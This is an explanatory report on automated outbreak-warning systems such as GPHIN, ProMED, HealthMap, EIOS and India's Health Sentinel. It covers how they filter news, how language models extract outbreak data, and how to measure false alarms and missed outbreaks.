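# Lessons from automated disease surveillance for AI early-warning oversight

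## How outbreak-warning systems work

Outbreak-warning systems search news reports, e-mails, official bulletins and other open sources for early signs of disease and other threats to public health. The first appeared in the mid-1990s, as e-mail and then the web began to carry local news across borders within hours. In most systems, software now collects and sorts the reports, and people judge what they mean and whom to tell. Public health agencies have divided the work this way for more than twenty-five years, so their experience is useful to anyone who builds, runs or evaluates an automated detector whose alarms go to human reviewers.

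### Why official reports come late

The systems exist because governments tend to report outbreaks late. Cash and Narasimhan point out in *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* (2000) that developing countries largely lack the trained staff, laboratories and money that surveillance needs. In *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2009), Keller, Blench and colleagues add that governments worry about trade and tourism, need clearance from several levels of officials, and tend to err on the conservative side. A local reporter who hears of deaths at the hospital can publish without a laboratory result and, where the press is free, without clearance from a ministry. Keller and colleagues, who built some of the systems, write that almost all the major outbreaks investigated by the World Health Organization (WHO) first come to light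 through such informal sources.

The 1994 plague reports from Surat, a city in the Indian state of Gujarat, show what governments fear about reporting an outbreak. On 20 September a hospital there admitted seven patients with what looked like pneumonia. Two died within a day despite penicillin. Sputum samples contained rod-shaped bacteria that resembled the plague bacillus, and officials declared plague without waiting a week for laboratory confirmation. By 23 September the news was spreading around the world, and as many as 500,000 people fled Surat and the surrounding area. Within a week of the first reports, countries across Asia and the Eastern Mediterranean had stopped flights to and from India. Bangladesh halted the movement of goods and people at the border, and Italy embargoed all Indian goods, although WHO had asked for no restrictions on travel or trade. Most of the estimates that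 Cash and Narasimhan collected put India's losses above US$2 billion.

It is still hard to say how much plague there was. CDC, the US disease-control agency, warned in *Human Plague -- India, 1994* (1994), written during the outbreak, that most reports were unconfirmed. India had deliberately adopted a broad case definition, and the official count reached 876 cases and 52 deaths. A WHO team found evidence of a limited outbreak in Surat and no cases in India's major cities. A later Indian report, which Cash and Narasimhan cite, concluded that no case met WHO's bacteriological standard. Peru and Viet Nam had more confirmed plague than India in 1993 and 1994, but no country restricted trade or travel with either.

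These broadcasts from Surat gave Canadian officials the idea for the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report* (2021). Surat is an awkward founding case because India did not hide anything. It reported before its laboratories were ready and suffered heavily for doing so, and Cash and Narasimhan expected other governments to conclude that they should keep quiet. The news coverage was fast, but it also caused much of the damage. A system that scans the news for signs of disease therefore has to find outbreaks that governments have not reported and avoid amplifying reports that nobody has checked.

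### Two kinds of surveillance

The older way of watching for disease is *indicator-based surveillance*, in which public health agencies routinely collect structured health data, such as case counts from clinics and laboratories. Staff compare the numbers with a baseline and investigate anything that crosses a threshold. In *event-based surveillance*, they search news, rumours and other unstructured reports for events that could threaten public health.

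Indicator-based surveillance differs from event-based surveillance in using data that somebody designed for health monitoring beforehand. WHO's *Early detection, assessment and response to acute public health events* (2014), its guidance for national health authorities, illustrates the difference with pairs of examples. A central pharmacy's report that sales of antimalarial drugs in a malaria-free area have exceeded the normal pattern is indicator-based, while a single pharmacist's mention to the local health office that he is running out of the same drugs is event-based. Attendance data from a set of monitored schools are also indicator-based, while a factory director's call complaining that too many workers are off sick is event-based. The same outbreak could be behind both reports in each pair.

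Indicator-based surveillance can miss a new pathogen or a chemical poisoning altogether, because its reporting forms list specific known diseases, such as cholera. It is also often slow. Arınık, Interdonato and colleagues (2023), in *An evaluation framework for comparing epidemic intelligence systems*, attribute the delay in official animal-disease reporting to its reliance on laboratory-confirmed cases. Event-based surveillance can pick up almost anything that people talk about, so it also picks up a great deal that is wrong or irrelevant.

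Event-based surveillance can also become indicator-based. A health ministry might begin by noticing heat waves in the news and later set up a regular feed of temperatures with agreed thresholds. WHO advises countries to strengthen their routine surveillance first where they can, and to supplement it with event-based methods for what it misses, such as remote regions and rare or emerging diseases.

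### From signal to event to alert

WHO's guidance uses three terms in a fixed order. Suppose, for example, that a small regional news site reports that nine workers at a live-poultry market have gone to hospital with serious breathing trouble and that two have died.

The story arrives as raw information and must pass *triage*, which sorts incoming reports by whether they need attention and how soon. WHO splits triage into filtering, which removes duplicates and irrelevant items, and selection, which compares the remaining reports with the country's priorities. A report of a mild illness in its usual season would be dropped at selection. The poultry-market story stays in and becomes a **signal**, an unverified report that may point to a threat.

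The next step is *verification*, which means finding out whether the reported event is real. An official telephones the hospital, where doctors confirm two deaths and eight patients, not nine, but do not know the cause. Now that somebody has verified the signal, it is called an **event**. An event does not need a diagnosis, since WHO's definition expressly includes events of unknown origin. If the hospital had no such patients and nobody else could confirm the story, the official would discard it as a false rumour.

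The last step is *risk assessment*, in which assessors judge how serious the event could become and what response it needs. Under WHO's method, they consider the hazard (what the agent might be), the exposure (who has been in contact with it) and the context. Suppose samples point to avian influenza and the market supplies three provinces. The assessors decide that someone must trace the birds and warn hospitals, so the event is now an **alert**, meaning an event that has been verified, assessed for risk and found to need action. If the cause had been fumes from a faulty generator that the owner had already removed, the assessors might have closed the case without the event becoming an alert, even though it was real.

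Field organisations also use this vocabulary. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières took its definitions for a warning database in Ethiopia from WHO, according to *Evaluation of a multi-component early warning system for pastoralist populations*. The operators of the big monitoring systems use the terms more loosely, which causes confusion. HealthMap, a system based in Boston, applies the word "alert" to any information on a previously unidentified outbreak, and Keller and colleagues report that it averages 133.5 disease alerts a day. WHO would call nearly all of these signals. A "GPHIN Alert" from GPHIN is an e-mail linking to one article that its analysts have only partly verified. Comparing the number of alerts from two systems therefore requires knowing at which of the three stages each operator is counting.

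### The main systems

The Canadian review panel sorts the systems into three types. In a *moderated* system, people select the reports. In an *automated* system, software collects, filters and displays them. In a *partly moderated* system, software filters the reports and people make the decisions.

**ProMED**, the Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases, is the best-known moderated system. Stephen Morse, one of its founders, recounts its history in the Institute of Medicine's *Surveillance Networks* (2007). A group of scientists started ProMED in 1993 under the Federation of American Scientists to plan a worldwide network of laboratories and disease centres. Its members had no reliable way to write to one another (in Russia they had fax machines but no money for fax paper), so in 1994 they set up an e-mail list, and then noticed that people could use it to report outbreaks. The International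 Society for Infectious Diseases, a non-profit body, took it over in 1999, although the Canadian panel credits the society with launching ProMED in 1994.

Doctors, laboratory scientists, officials, journalists and interested laypeople send reports to ProMED, and its editors also search the press. A moderator with expertise in the subject checks each report for plausibility, edits it, usually adds a comment and posts it. If a report is uncertain, the moderator can post it as a request for information from readers. At the time of Morse's account, ProMED received about 100 e-mails a day and published seven to ten posts from them. One early report was of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a mosquito-borne disease, in Venezuela. The government denied it, and the health minister resigned after it was confirmed. The Canadian panel put ProMED's readership at nearly 80,000 subscribers in 2021, but MacKinnon,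 writing as the society's chief executive in *Statement on the future of ProMED*, puts its e-mail readership at 20,000.

**GPHIN**, the Canadian government's system, is the standard example of a partly moderated system. Health Canada and WHO began the prototype in 1997 and deployed it in 1999. It worked only in English and French, and analysts translated articles from other languages by hand. A new version in 2004 added machine translation. The system draws mainly on commercial news databases. Software removes some of each day's articles and scores the rest, which a team of analysts covering nine languages then reads. The Public Health Agency of Canada panel calls GPHIN the first system to combine automated and human analysis, and notes that this costs more than automation alone because of the expertise it requires. WHO, foreign health agencies and Canadian officials receive its output. Outside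 users once paid for subscriptions, which in 2007 cost between 30,000 and 200,000 Canadian dollars a year, depending on the service.

**MedISys**, the Medical Information System, is an automated system the European Union set up in 2004. It runs on a general news-monitoring service built by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science department. According to the Institute of Medicine volume, by 2007 MedISys was scanning about 800 news and medical sites in 25 languages, far more languages than GPHIN covered, and only EU member states had access.

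**HealthMap** started in September 2006 at Boston Children's Hospital. It gathers reports from news aggregators, ProMED, WHO and other official sources, uses text-processing software to identify the disease and location, and puts the results on a free public map. In its first year or so, news media supplied 92.8 per cent of its reports and ProMED 6.5 per cent. HealthMap and ProMED are therefore not independent sources, because a single ProMED post can appear in both.

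The label "automated" is a poor guide to how much human work a system involves. The Canadian panel and Arınık and colleagues both class HealthMap as fully automated, but Keller and colleagues, several of whom worked on HealthMap, mention that a person scanned all of its alerts every day. Because of that check, HealthMap could arguably be called partly moderated under the panel's definition. A daily scan may not meet the definition used by Arınık and colleagues, who reserve their middle category for systems with a dedicated team that assesses and verifies the output.

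**BlueDot** is a private company in Toronto, founded by the physician Kamran Khan. Its software combines news and official reports with airline travel and other data to estimate where an outbreak has begun and where it may spread. The company's specialists review the results, which it sells to clients including governments and businesses.

**Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources** (EIOS) is WHO's attempt to pool these feeds. It dates from 2017 and grew partly out of a project in which the G7 countries and Mexico tested whether they could combine data from separate systems. WHO leads it and the Joint Research Centre helps to build it. In 2021 GPHIN alone supplied a fifth of its input. Its users do most of the human work. They are analysts in health ministries and international bodies who search one shared stream of articles and decide what to pursue. By the end of 2025, according to WHO's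 *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources*, 120 countries and 30 organisations and networks were using it. On the same page, an official of the World Organisation for Animal Health credits EIOS with roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the official reports of exceptional animal-health events that his organisation receives. This figure measures results, though it comes from a testimonial on WHO's own site. According to the EIOS newsletter, a second version with more AI reached users in September 2025.

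### What the International Health Regulations changed

For the first decade of these systems, a newspaper story about an outbreak had no legal standing. The International Health Regulations are the treaty that governs how states report health threats to one another, and the 1969 version covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. It allowed WHO to act only on notifications from governments. Even so, WHO was already circulating a list of unconfirmed outbreaks to a limited group of officials and scientists, who tried to follow them up. The World Health Assembly called for a revision in 1995, but the work gained pace only during the 2003 epidemic of SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease. The new regulations date from 2005 and came into force in 2007.

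WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* require a state to notify WHO of any event that may amount to an international emergency, whatever the cause, within 24 hours of assessing it. *IHR Brief 2* adds that states have 48 hours to assess reports of urgent events. The larger change for event-based surveillance is that Articles 9 and 10 of the regulations now let WHO take account of reports from unofficial sources. WHO must assess these reports, and before acting on one it must consult the state concerned and try to obtain verification. If the event may be an international emergency, the state then has 24 hours to give at least a first reply or an acknowledgement, along with whatever public health information is available. WHO may keep the source of a report confidential only where it can justify doing so.

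An article that GPHIN's software finds at night can lead, the next day, to a question that a government is legally required to answer, though this duty does not ensure that the answer is true. If a state refuses WHO's offer to help assess the event and the risk is large enough, the 2005 text said that WHO "may" share what it knows with other states. Amendments adopted in 2024 changed "may" to "should". The amended text applies to 182 of the 196 countries that are parties to the regulations, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations* overview. These articles of the regulations set no penalty for a state that stays silent, and states still have the economic reasons for silence that India's experience showed.

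### Two meanings of "AI early-warning oversight"

This discussion covers two meanings of "AI early-warning oversight". The first is human oversight of automated alarms, which GPHIN analysts do daily when they decide whether a machine-selected article deserves attention. The second is early warning of harm from AI malfunction or misuse, where the first sign may come from a user, a journalist or other software.

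## Collecting reports and filtering them by machine

On a typical day in 2021, GPHIN's software collected about 7,000 news articles and passed about 3,500 of them to analysts, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada review panel. The analysts published 1,000 to 1,500 of these in a database for just under 1,000 subscribers around the world. They also chose the most interesting articles for the Daily Report, an e-mail to just under 500 Canadian officials. During COVID-19, the number published rose to between 2,500 and 3,000 a day.

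The first analysts logged in at 6 am, sent the Daily Report by 8:30 and handed over at 2 pm to colleagues who worked until midnight. Nobody worked overnight or on Saturdays, but the software ran continuously, so it published some items and discarded others with no analyst on duty.

### What the software does to an article

Filtering starts before the software counts any articles. Analysts write search queries for commercial news databases, and the software fetches the articles that match. In the version that Keller and colleagues described in 2009, it did this every 15 minutes. An article that matches no query is not among the 7,000 articles, and nobody can find it later in GPHIN's files.

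Articles that match go through five automated steps: removing duplicates, adding metadata, assigning categories, translating, and scoring for relevance. Engineers at Canada's National Research Council, which rebuilt the system, explain how the steps work in *Global Public Health Surveillance using Media Reports* (Carter, Stojanovic and colleagues, 2020).

The software first looks for duplicates, because many outlets print the same agency story. It treats two articles as near-copies if enough of their three-word sequences match. It keeps the copies, groups them, and uses the earliest version to represent the group. An important update can look like a copy. A 200-word story contains 198 overlapping three-word sequences, and changing "two" deaths to "five" alters only three of them, so more than 98 per cent still match. The engineers added a separate tool to pick out changes such as a new death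 count. The software can also miss a match, which makes one agency report look like several independent ones. Some GPHIN analysts told the Canadian panel that they had to check the grouping by hand to avoid gaps in coverage, though others disagreed.

The software then adds metadata, meaning labels for the places, diseases, people and organisations in the text. Places are hard to label correctly. To choose between London in England and London in Ontario, the software uses the article's place of publication, which fails when an Ontario newspaper covers an outbreak in London, England. An article may also name several countries, such as the one with the outbreak, one sending doctors, and one that had a similar outbreak ten years ago. If the software picks the wrong country, the report is still in the database, but an analyst who searches for the country with the outbreak will not find it.

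Next, the software assigns each article to one or more categories, such as human disease, animal disease, chemical incident or unsafe product. The categories depend on lists of terms, and analysts have to add new terms as they appear, as they did with "COVID". An illness without a name is therefore the hardest to categorise, though it may be the most important to find.

Machine translation turns articles in other languages into English. Carter and colleagues call the results "somewhat noisy" and never use them as a full substitute for the original. For example, one Chinese character can mean "horse" or the surname Ma, and only the first meaning matters to someone tracking equine disease. Some of the software that runs after translation uses the English version, so a translation error can also lower an article's relevance score.

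The relevance score estimates whether an article is a first-hand report of a health event. It is meant to filter out opinion pieces, policy documents, retrospectives and false matches such as "Bieber fever", the craze for the singer Justin Bieber. The engineers trained the scoring software on about 1,400 documents, a fifth of what GPHIN now collects in a day. Software trained this way gives high scores to articles that resemble the relevant training examples, so it is likely to do worst on unfamiliar events, or on familiar events reported in an unfamiliar style. The Canadian panel also heard that analysts had no clearly documented method for labelling training examples, and that the plan for rebuilding the system had not set aside enough time for labelling.

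GPHIN also has a tool that searches articles each day for pairs of a keyword and a place that appear together more often than expected. It lists each new pair as a "narrative". Carter and colleagues report that as many as 10,000 articles yield only 20 to 50 new narratives a day, few enough for one analyst to read. Nobody knows how many outbreaks the tool misses. The government's close-out report on the rebuilding project, which the panel quotes, found such features hard to evaluate because there was no baseline.

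### Two cut-offs and the articles nobody reads

GPHIN automatically publishes articles with high relevance scores in its database, discards those with low scores, and sends the rest to analysts. This saves a great deal of reading and lets analysts focus on the articles whose relevance is least certain. But the high cut-off can let irrelevant articles through unchecked, and the low one can discard relevant articles before an analyst sees them.

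The publication cut-off can let false reports through because the score measures whether a text reads like an outbreak report, and a false report can read exactly like a true one. A vivid, mistaken story of the kind that spread from Surat in 1994 could score very highly and reach subscribers before anyone at GPHIN had looked at it. At least subscribers might notice the mistake, and an analyst could then correct it.

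If the software scores the only local report of a new disease below the discard cut-off, no analyst reads it and no subscriber complains, so the mistake goes unnoticed. Retraining may not correct it. GPHIN's software learns from articles that analysts have labelled, and if they label only the articles that reach them, the training data will include no wrongly discarded reports. The system could keep discarding such reports for years while every visible measure of its performance looked good.

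The Canadian panel gives no breakdown of the roughly 3,500 articles that are collected but don't reach human review. Presumably some are duplicates, some go straight into the database, and some are discarded. It is therefore unknown how many articles GPHIN discards for a low score, or how many of those mattered. After COVID-19 emerged, GPHIN's analysts searched the previous months' data for earlier signs of it and found none. The check was sensible, but searching backwards from a known outbreak can only uncover missed reports of that outbreak.

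Reading a random sample of the discarded articles would measure the loss directly. Suppose the software discards 3,000 articles a day and an analyst reads 100 of them, chosen at random, which adds about 3 per cent to the team's reading. After 30 days, the analyst has read 3,000 of 90,000 discarded articles. If six of the articles read should have been kept, the loss rate is 0.2 per cent, or about six articles a day. Because this estimate rests on only six articles, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from two to 13 a day. If the analyst found none, the filter could still be losing up to three a day.

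The analyst would also need to check whether GPHIN had picked up the same event from another article. Rejecting an article does no harm if it is the fortieth report of a cholera outbreak, but could be a disaster if it is the only report of a strange pneumonia. It would also make sense to sample more heavily just below the cut-off and in languages with few articles, then weight the results to keep the overall estimate correct. All of this requires keeping the articles the software rejects. The plan for Health Sentinel, India's national media-scanning system, includes a database of them.

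### How HealthMap, ProMED and BlueDot differ

HealthMap automates more of the work than GPHIN does. According to Keller and colleagues, its software collects reports every hour and maps them to the country, or in some countries to the province or city. It then sorts them into five groups: breaking news, warnings, follow-ups, background, and items unrelated to disease. Only breaking news, about half of the reports, appears on the map. The colour of each marker depends on how reliable the sources are and how many reports there are.

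HealthMap hides its "warning" group, which includes early concerns about disease in places such as disaster areas. Its designers were especially worried about overloading users, and the default map already showed more than 800 breaking reports from the previous 30 days. But a category that designers consider secondary may contain the earliest signs, so anyone who builds such a filter should test what each hidden category contains.

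ProMED relies on people at the collection stage too. According to the Canadian panel, its volunteers in 32 countries scan the media without algorithms, and readers also send in reports. A doctor can report an illness that no newspaper has covered and no search query was designed to find. But coverage then depends on who knows about ProMED, has time to write and feels safe doing so, and those gaps are harder to identify than gaps in a list of news sites. ProMED has since adopted some AI, at least for summaries, according to *Six AI Frontiers as Global Public Good* (2026), a personal blog post by an employee of Taiwan's disease-control agency.

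Once its software has located an outbreak, BlueDot uses airline passenger numbers from nearby airports to identify the cities most likely to receive infected travellers. According to the same blog post, BlueDot sells alerts at three levels of severity. GPHIN took part in a pilot project with BlueDot that used flight data from the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body.

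Flight data helps to decide which reports matter most to a particular client. It is more useful for ranking and risk assessment than for detection, because it cannot reveal an outbreak that nobody has reported. It also depends on the earlier steps, so if the software mistakes one London for another, it will calculate the wrong routes. Flight data also leaves out people who travel by road, rail or boat, and many outbreaks cross land borders this way.

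### Choosing what to read

The choice of sources limits what a surveillance system can detect. In 2021, 84 per cent of GPHIN's input came from Factiva, a news database owned by Dow Jones, for which Canada paid 1.8 million Canadian dollars every two years. Web feeds from health agencies and from news sites outside Factiva supplied 11 per cent. Selected Twitter accounts and news aggregators such as Google News each supplied 2 per cent, and analysts found the remaining 1 per cent by hand.

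GPHIN has good reasons to buy most of its input from one company. It gets many publications through one contract, and the Canadian panel thought GPHIN's analysts had become so skilled at searching Factiva that no other country could easily replace them. But any gaps in Factiva's coverage also affect GPHIN, and a price rise or technical failure at one company could cut off most of its news. The contract also makes outside checks harder. Before opening its data to researchers, GPHIN would have to confirm that its suppliers allow it, and Dow Jones itself sells access to universities.

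The panel was reassured by the number of monitoring systems worldwide, since one may catch what another misses. But this helps only to the extent that their sources differ. If the fifth of EIOS's input supplied by GPHIN, Canada's system, had the same mix of sources as GPHIN overall, about 17 per cent of EIOS's input came from Factiva. Keller and colleagues had already asked in 2009 whether systems that pay for news detect the same events as systems like HealthMap that use free sources.

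The most obvious gap is in languages. GPHIN handles about ten, which leaves out most of those spoken in South Asia and Africa. India's government has gone furthest to close this gap at home, with a system called Health Sentinel that covers news in 13 languages, including Telugu, Marathi and Assamese. *Health Sentinel* (Pant, Grandhe and colleagues, 2025) describes how Wadhwani AI, an Indian research institute, built the system with the National Centre for Disease Control. The team compiled 7,000 disease terms by translating names and by spelling them out in Indian scripts. The big web archives and news aggregators missed some regional news sites, so the team wrote separate software to collect from those.

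The system blocks a list of foreign news sites, which removes more than 90 per cent of the irrelevant articles about other countries. But it could also remove a Nepali or Bangladeshi newspaper's report of an outbreak a few kilometres from the Indian border.

In many places, people get their local news from the radio. *ACHS Webinar 2025 Slides* (Morgan, 2025) describes a WHO project to transcribe African radio broadcasts and feed the text into EIOS. The project covers online and FM stations and uses speech recognition adapted to African languages and dialects. The countries involved are South Sudan and Tanzania. Ghana's EIOS co-ordinator told the EIOS newsletter in November 2025 that the new version of EIOS held "great promise" for adding relevant local sources, which implies that the old one had too few.

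Censorship is harder to fix with better software, because a filter cannot recover a story that journalists were unable to print. On a map, the censored country will look the same as a healthy one. ProMED partly avoids this problem by letting doctors and laboratory staff write to it directly. Other systems could count how many articles of any kind they normally receive from each region. If the count drops suddenly or has always been close to zero, analysts should not treat a lack of outbreak reports from that region as evidence of health.

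### Whether to add social media

GPHIN's analysts wanted the system to cover more social media because they increasingly saw early reports there. Officials also use social media to release information. WHO's Western Pacific office used a tweet to make the first official statement that COVID-19 could pass between people. The Canadian panel also cites an Ebola outbreak in West Africa that health professionals identified three days before WHO announced it, with the help of smartphone and Twitter data.

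In the Ebola example, Twitter was three days ahead of an official announcement, but that does not show it was faster than local newspapers, which GPHIN already monitors. Adding social media would justify the cost only if it revealed outbreaks earlier than the existing sources do, or revealed some that they miss.

Monitoring social media has considerable drawbacks. Short posts often lack the context analysts need to judge them, the people who post are not representative of the population, and bots and AI-generated video make verification harder. GPHIN's analysts were already selecting posts by hand and had no time to do more. A contractor tried to build a tool to collect posts automatically but failed, partly because of the government's computer-security rules. The panel recommended that GPHIN keep exploring social media. Following a chosen list of officials, doctors and local reporters, much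 as GPHIN already did on a small scale, looks like a better first step than trying to read everything.

### Language models in working systems

By 2025, large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were doing some of this work every day. Developers use them mainly for extraction, turning each article into a structured record of the disease, the place and the number of cases or deaths. The best published measurements come from Health Sentinel, which has run since April 2022. It processes around 375,000 articles a day and reduces them to about 150 distinct health events for experts to review.

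Simple rules first remove articles that are old, from blocked sites or in unsupported languages, so only some of the 375,000 articles reach a language model. About 87 per cent of the remaining articles are irrelevant, so a smaller, cheaper model classifies each one as relevant or not. The system then translates the relevant ones into English, drops any that do not mention both a disease and a place in India, and extracts events from the rest. Finally, it groups reports of the same event, but only within a single day, so an outbreak in the news all week can appear as several events.

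The classifier keeps about 96 per cent of relevant articles, and the figure varies little between languages. Of every 10,000 articles that reach it, about 1,300 are relevant, so it would lose about 52. Many of these will concern outbreaks that other articles also cover. But three such filters in a row would keep only 88 per cent of relevant articles if their errors were independent.

The figures for Indian languages may not reflect how well the classifier works on real news in those languages. Pant and colleagues labelled 34,527 articles in English and produced the other 12 training sets by machine translation. If the test articles were produced the same way, the scores measure how well the classifier handles translated English, and a real Telugu newspaper may describe an outbreak quite differently.

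The developers compared five methods for extracting events on 1,005 articles, 610 of which reported health events. The F1 score in the table, which is at best 1, combines the share of extracted events that were correct with the share of real events that the method extracted.

| Method | F1 score for events | Exact matches | Relevant articles in which it found at least one event |
|---|---|---|---|
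| Older question-answering software | 0.40 | 37% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open model) | 0.50 | 43% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B (open model) | 0.52 | 45% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.61 | 54% | 95% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.68 | 61% | 92% |

Language models were a large improvement on the older software. One headline reported that a mysterious disease in the town of Eluru had killed one person, and included the words "347 Falls Ill". The older software recorded 347 deaths from a disease called "Falls", while GPT-4o mini correctly recorded 347 cases and one death. But even GPT-4o mini got the details exactly right only about 60% of the time. The models did poorly when an article covered several events, and they sometimes recorded new cases as a running total.

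GPT-4o mini had the best overall score but found no events in about 49 of the 610 relevant articles, compared with about 24 for Gemma, a small model that anyone can download. When people review every event anyway, they can correct a wrong number more easily than they can recover a missing event, so Gemma might be a reasonable choice for an early-warning system despite its lower overall score. Health Sentinel reduces the number of missed events by running the model again, with different instructions, on articles that yielded none.

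These models are old by late-2026 standards, and current ones would probably do better on the same test, but a better model would not fix all the errors. The translation software sometimes garbles the names of diseases and places. When the developers retrained it to handle names better, its translations got worse overall. The system also reads only the title and short description of each article, because advertisements and other clutter make the full text hard to extract. Any model will therefore miss an outbreak mentioned only in the body of an article.

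The test is also limited because its articles came from the earlier system, in which people scanned the media by hand, so it does not measure how the software handles stories those people never found. Results from daily use help a little. In 2024, Health Sentinel supplied 96 per cent of the events that India's surveillance team published, and manual scanning supplied the other 4 per cent. The software therefore missed some events, or at least found them later than people did. The true share of missed events could be higher than 4 per cent, since both the software and the people may have missed some.

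Public claims about Health Sentinel are less careful. Pant and colleagues report that the number of published events rose by 150 per cent compared with the years of manual scanning. IANS's *India to leverage AI, real-time data analytics to boost disease surveillance* applies the same 150 per cent to the 95,000 events that the software had flagged, and also reports a 98 per cent cut in workload. But experts had shortlisted only about 3,500 of those 95,000 events as potential outbreaks. Counts of alerts vary too, and comparing any of these totals requires knowing what each one includes. According to The Hitavada's *NCDC’s AI tool helped issue over 5,000 alerts* (2025), the developers told the Press Trust of India that they had sent more than 5,000 by April 2025. PIB, the Indian government's press office, credits a group of AI health tools with over 4,500 between 2022 and 2025.

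Other working systems have published less about their accuracy. The EIOS newsletter on the launch of version 2.0 gives no error rates for the system's AI. EIOS also still uses keyword lists. In the first half of 2025, its team added categories for human metapneumovirus, a common respiratory virus, and for carbon monoxide poisoning, and translated keywords for many existing categories into Mongolian and Georgian. These lists are easy to inspect and correct, but they cover a topic only after someone has thought to add it.

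BEACON, a public outbreak-reporting service that Boston University and HealthMap launched in April 2025, gives language models a larger role. The blog post *Six AI Frontiers as Global Public Good* describes several AI agents that extract facts from a report, assess the source's credibility, judge severity and urgency, and write a draft. Editors review and expand every draft before publication. The underlying model was trained on material in 31 languages. The post recommends BEACON highly but doesn't give error rates for the agents. Because the agents judge credibility and urgency before an editor sees the draft, their mistakes could affect the editor's judgment as well as the text.

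The European Commission's Joint Research Centre uses three open models to extract data every day from WHO's Disease Outbreak News, a series of official outbreak reports. *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph* (Consoli, Coletti and colleagues, 2025) explains that the models vote on each item. If two of them read 15 cases and one reads 17, the database records 15. Voting works best when the models make different mistakes, but two of these three are versions of the same base model, Mistral, so they may share an error and outvote the third. WHO staff have also already checked the reports, which are tidily written, so success with them would be only weak evidence of how well the models would perform on raw local news.

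### Tools still in development

WHO is also working on software that would collect data from more kinds of web page. According to WHO's *eios collaboration*, the software will read images and PDF documents, use language models among other techniques, and extract figures such as the number of suspected or confirmed cases. This could help with countries that publish case counts as scanned bulletins. The errors in the table above would also arise here, where a misread digit could look like a sudden rise in cases.

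*ARIES* (Wattamwar and Akwafuo, 2026) is a prototype that goes further towards automating an analyst's work. Its "manager" agent divides a question among three other agents: one searches medical papers, one US health statistics and one WHO's outbreak reports. All three sources contain information already published through official or scientific channels, so ARIES could help to investigate a known outbreak but is poorly placed to find a new one.

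In their experiment with ARIES, Wattamwar and Akwafuo put one question about mpox to four combinations of models and compared the length of the answers and the number of sources. The shortest answer had 323 words and three sources, with placeholders instead of links, and the longest had 2,962 words and 20 sources. They did not measure how many of the statements were true, and no epidemiologist answered the same question, so the experiment does not test their conclusion that ARIES works faster than people and cross-checks sources better.

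## Measuring false alarms and missed outbreaks

A detector can raise a false alarm or miss an outbreak. Loosening its filter usually reduces misses but increases false alarms, so neither error rate is very informative without the other. Misses are also much harder to count, because reviewers never see them.

### The basic measures

To score a detector, evaluators sort items into four groups.

| | Real event | Not a real event |
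|---|---|---|
| System raised an alarm | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| System raised no alarm | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

They then calculate three ratios:

- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real events that the system detects.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of irrelevant items that the system correctly leaves out.
- Positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that turn out to be real.

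Sensitivity, the share of real events that the system caught, is easy to confuse with positive predictive value, the share of alarms that were real. In its framework for evaluating outbreak detection, CDC asks evaluators to consider the balance between the two, along with timeliness.

Timeliness is a difference between two dates:

- Timeliness = reference date − date of first detection.

A result of +5 means that the system was five days ahead of the reference date. That date might be that of the first patient's illness, the laboratory result or the official announcement. Most evaluations of news-scanning systems use the official announcement, so a slow government makes a system look fast. Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, counts from the start of the event, which is a harder test. According to *Establishing an early warning event management system at Africa CDC*, the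 agency detected 16 per cent of events within seven days of their start in 2020 and 41 per cent in 2022.

An average lead time can also leave out the events on which a system was late. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea*, matched 15 events in the Korean disease-control agency's records with events that WHO had posted between June and October 2023. The agency had found eight of them using WHO's EIOS platform, on average about 20 days before WHO posted them. It had learned of the other seven from WHO. Counting those seven as a lead of zero would lower the average to about 11 days.

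### Why most alarms are false when real events are rare

GPHIN's software sends about 3,500 articles a day to its analysts. Suppose seven of them concern important events, and a new filter has 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity. The filter would pass 90 per cent of the seven important articles, or about six, and 5 per cent of the other 3,493, or about 175.

| | Articles that matter | Other articles | Total |
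|---|---|---|---|
| Filter passes | 6 | 175 | 181 |
| Filter rejects | 1 | 3,318 | 3,319 |
| Total | 7 | 3,493 | 3,500 |

The positive predictive value is therefore about 3.5 per cent, and an analyst would read roughly 28 irrelevant articles for each one that matters. The arithmetic is the same for any rare event. If *p* is the base rate, meaning the share of all items that are real, then:

- Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

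Here the base rate *p* is 0.2 per cent, so low that better sensitivity hardly changes the predictive value. A filter that caught all seven articles would still have a predictive value of only 3.9 per cent. Raising specificity from 95 to 99 per cent would cut the irrelevant articles from 175 to 35 and lift the predictive value to 15 per cent.

The base rate also changes with the season and the news. If 70 of the 3,500 articles mattered, as they might during an epidemic, the original filter, unchanged, would have a predictive value of 27 per cent. Comparing two systems' predictive values is therefore fair only if both have processed the same material.

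Overall accuracy, the share of all items that a filter classifies correctly, is an even worse guide. The filter in the example classifies 95 per cent of articles correctly, but a filter that rejected every article would score 99.8 per cent without ever finding an outbreak.

A filter with a predictive value of 3.5 per cent can still be very useful. It cuts the day's reading from 3,500 articles to 181 while missing about one important article, and an article it passes is about 17 times as likely to be important as one picked at random. Whether the reduction is worthwhile depends on what the missed article was about.

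### Seven systems and 29 bird-flu events

*Evaluation of Epidemic Intelligence Systems Integrated in the Early Alerting and Reporting* (Barboza, Vaillant and colleagues, 2013) tested seven systems, all on H5N1 influenza, a bird flu that can also infect people, in March 2010. The systems were GPHIN, HealthMap, MedISys, ProMED, Argus (a moderated system at Georgetown University), and two automated systems, BioCaster in Japan and PULS in Finland. The reference list contained 29 events: 14 involving human cases, reported by WHO, and 15 outbreaks in animals, reported by the World Organisation for Animal Health.

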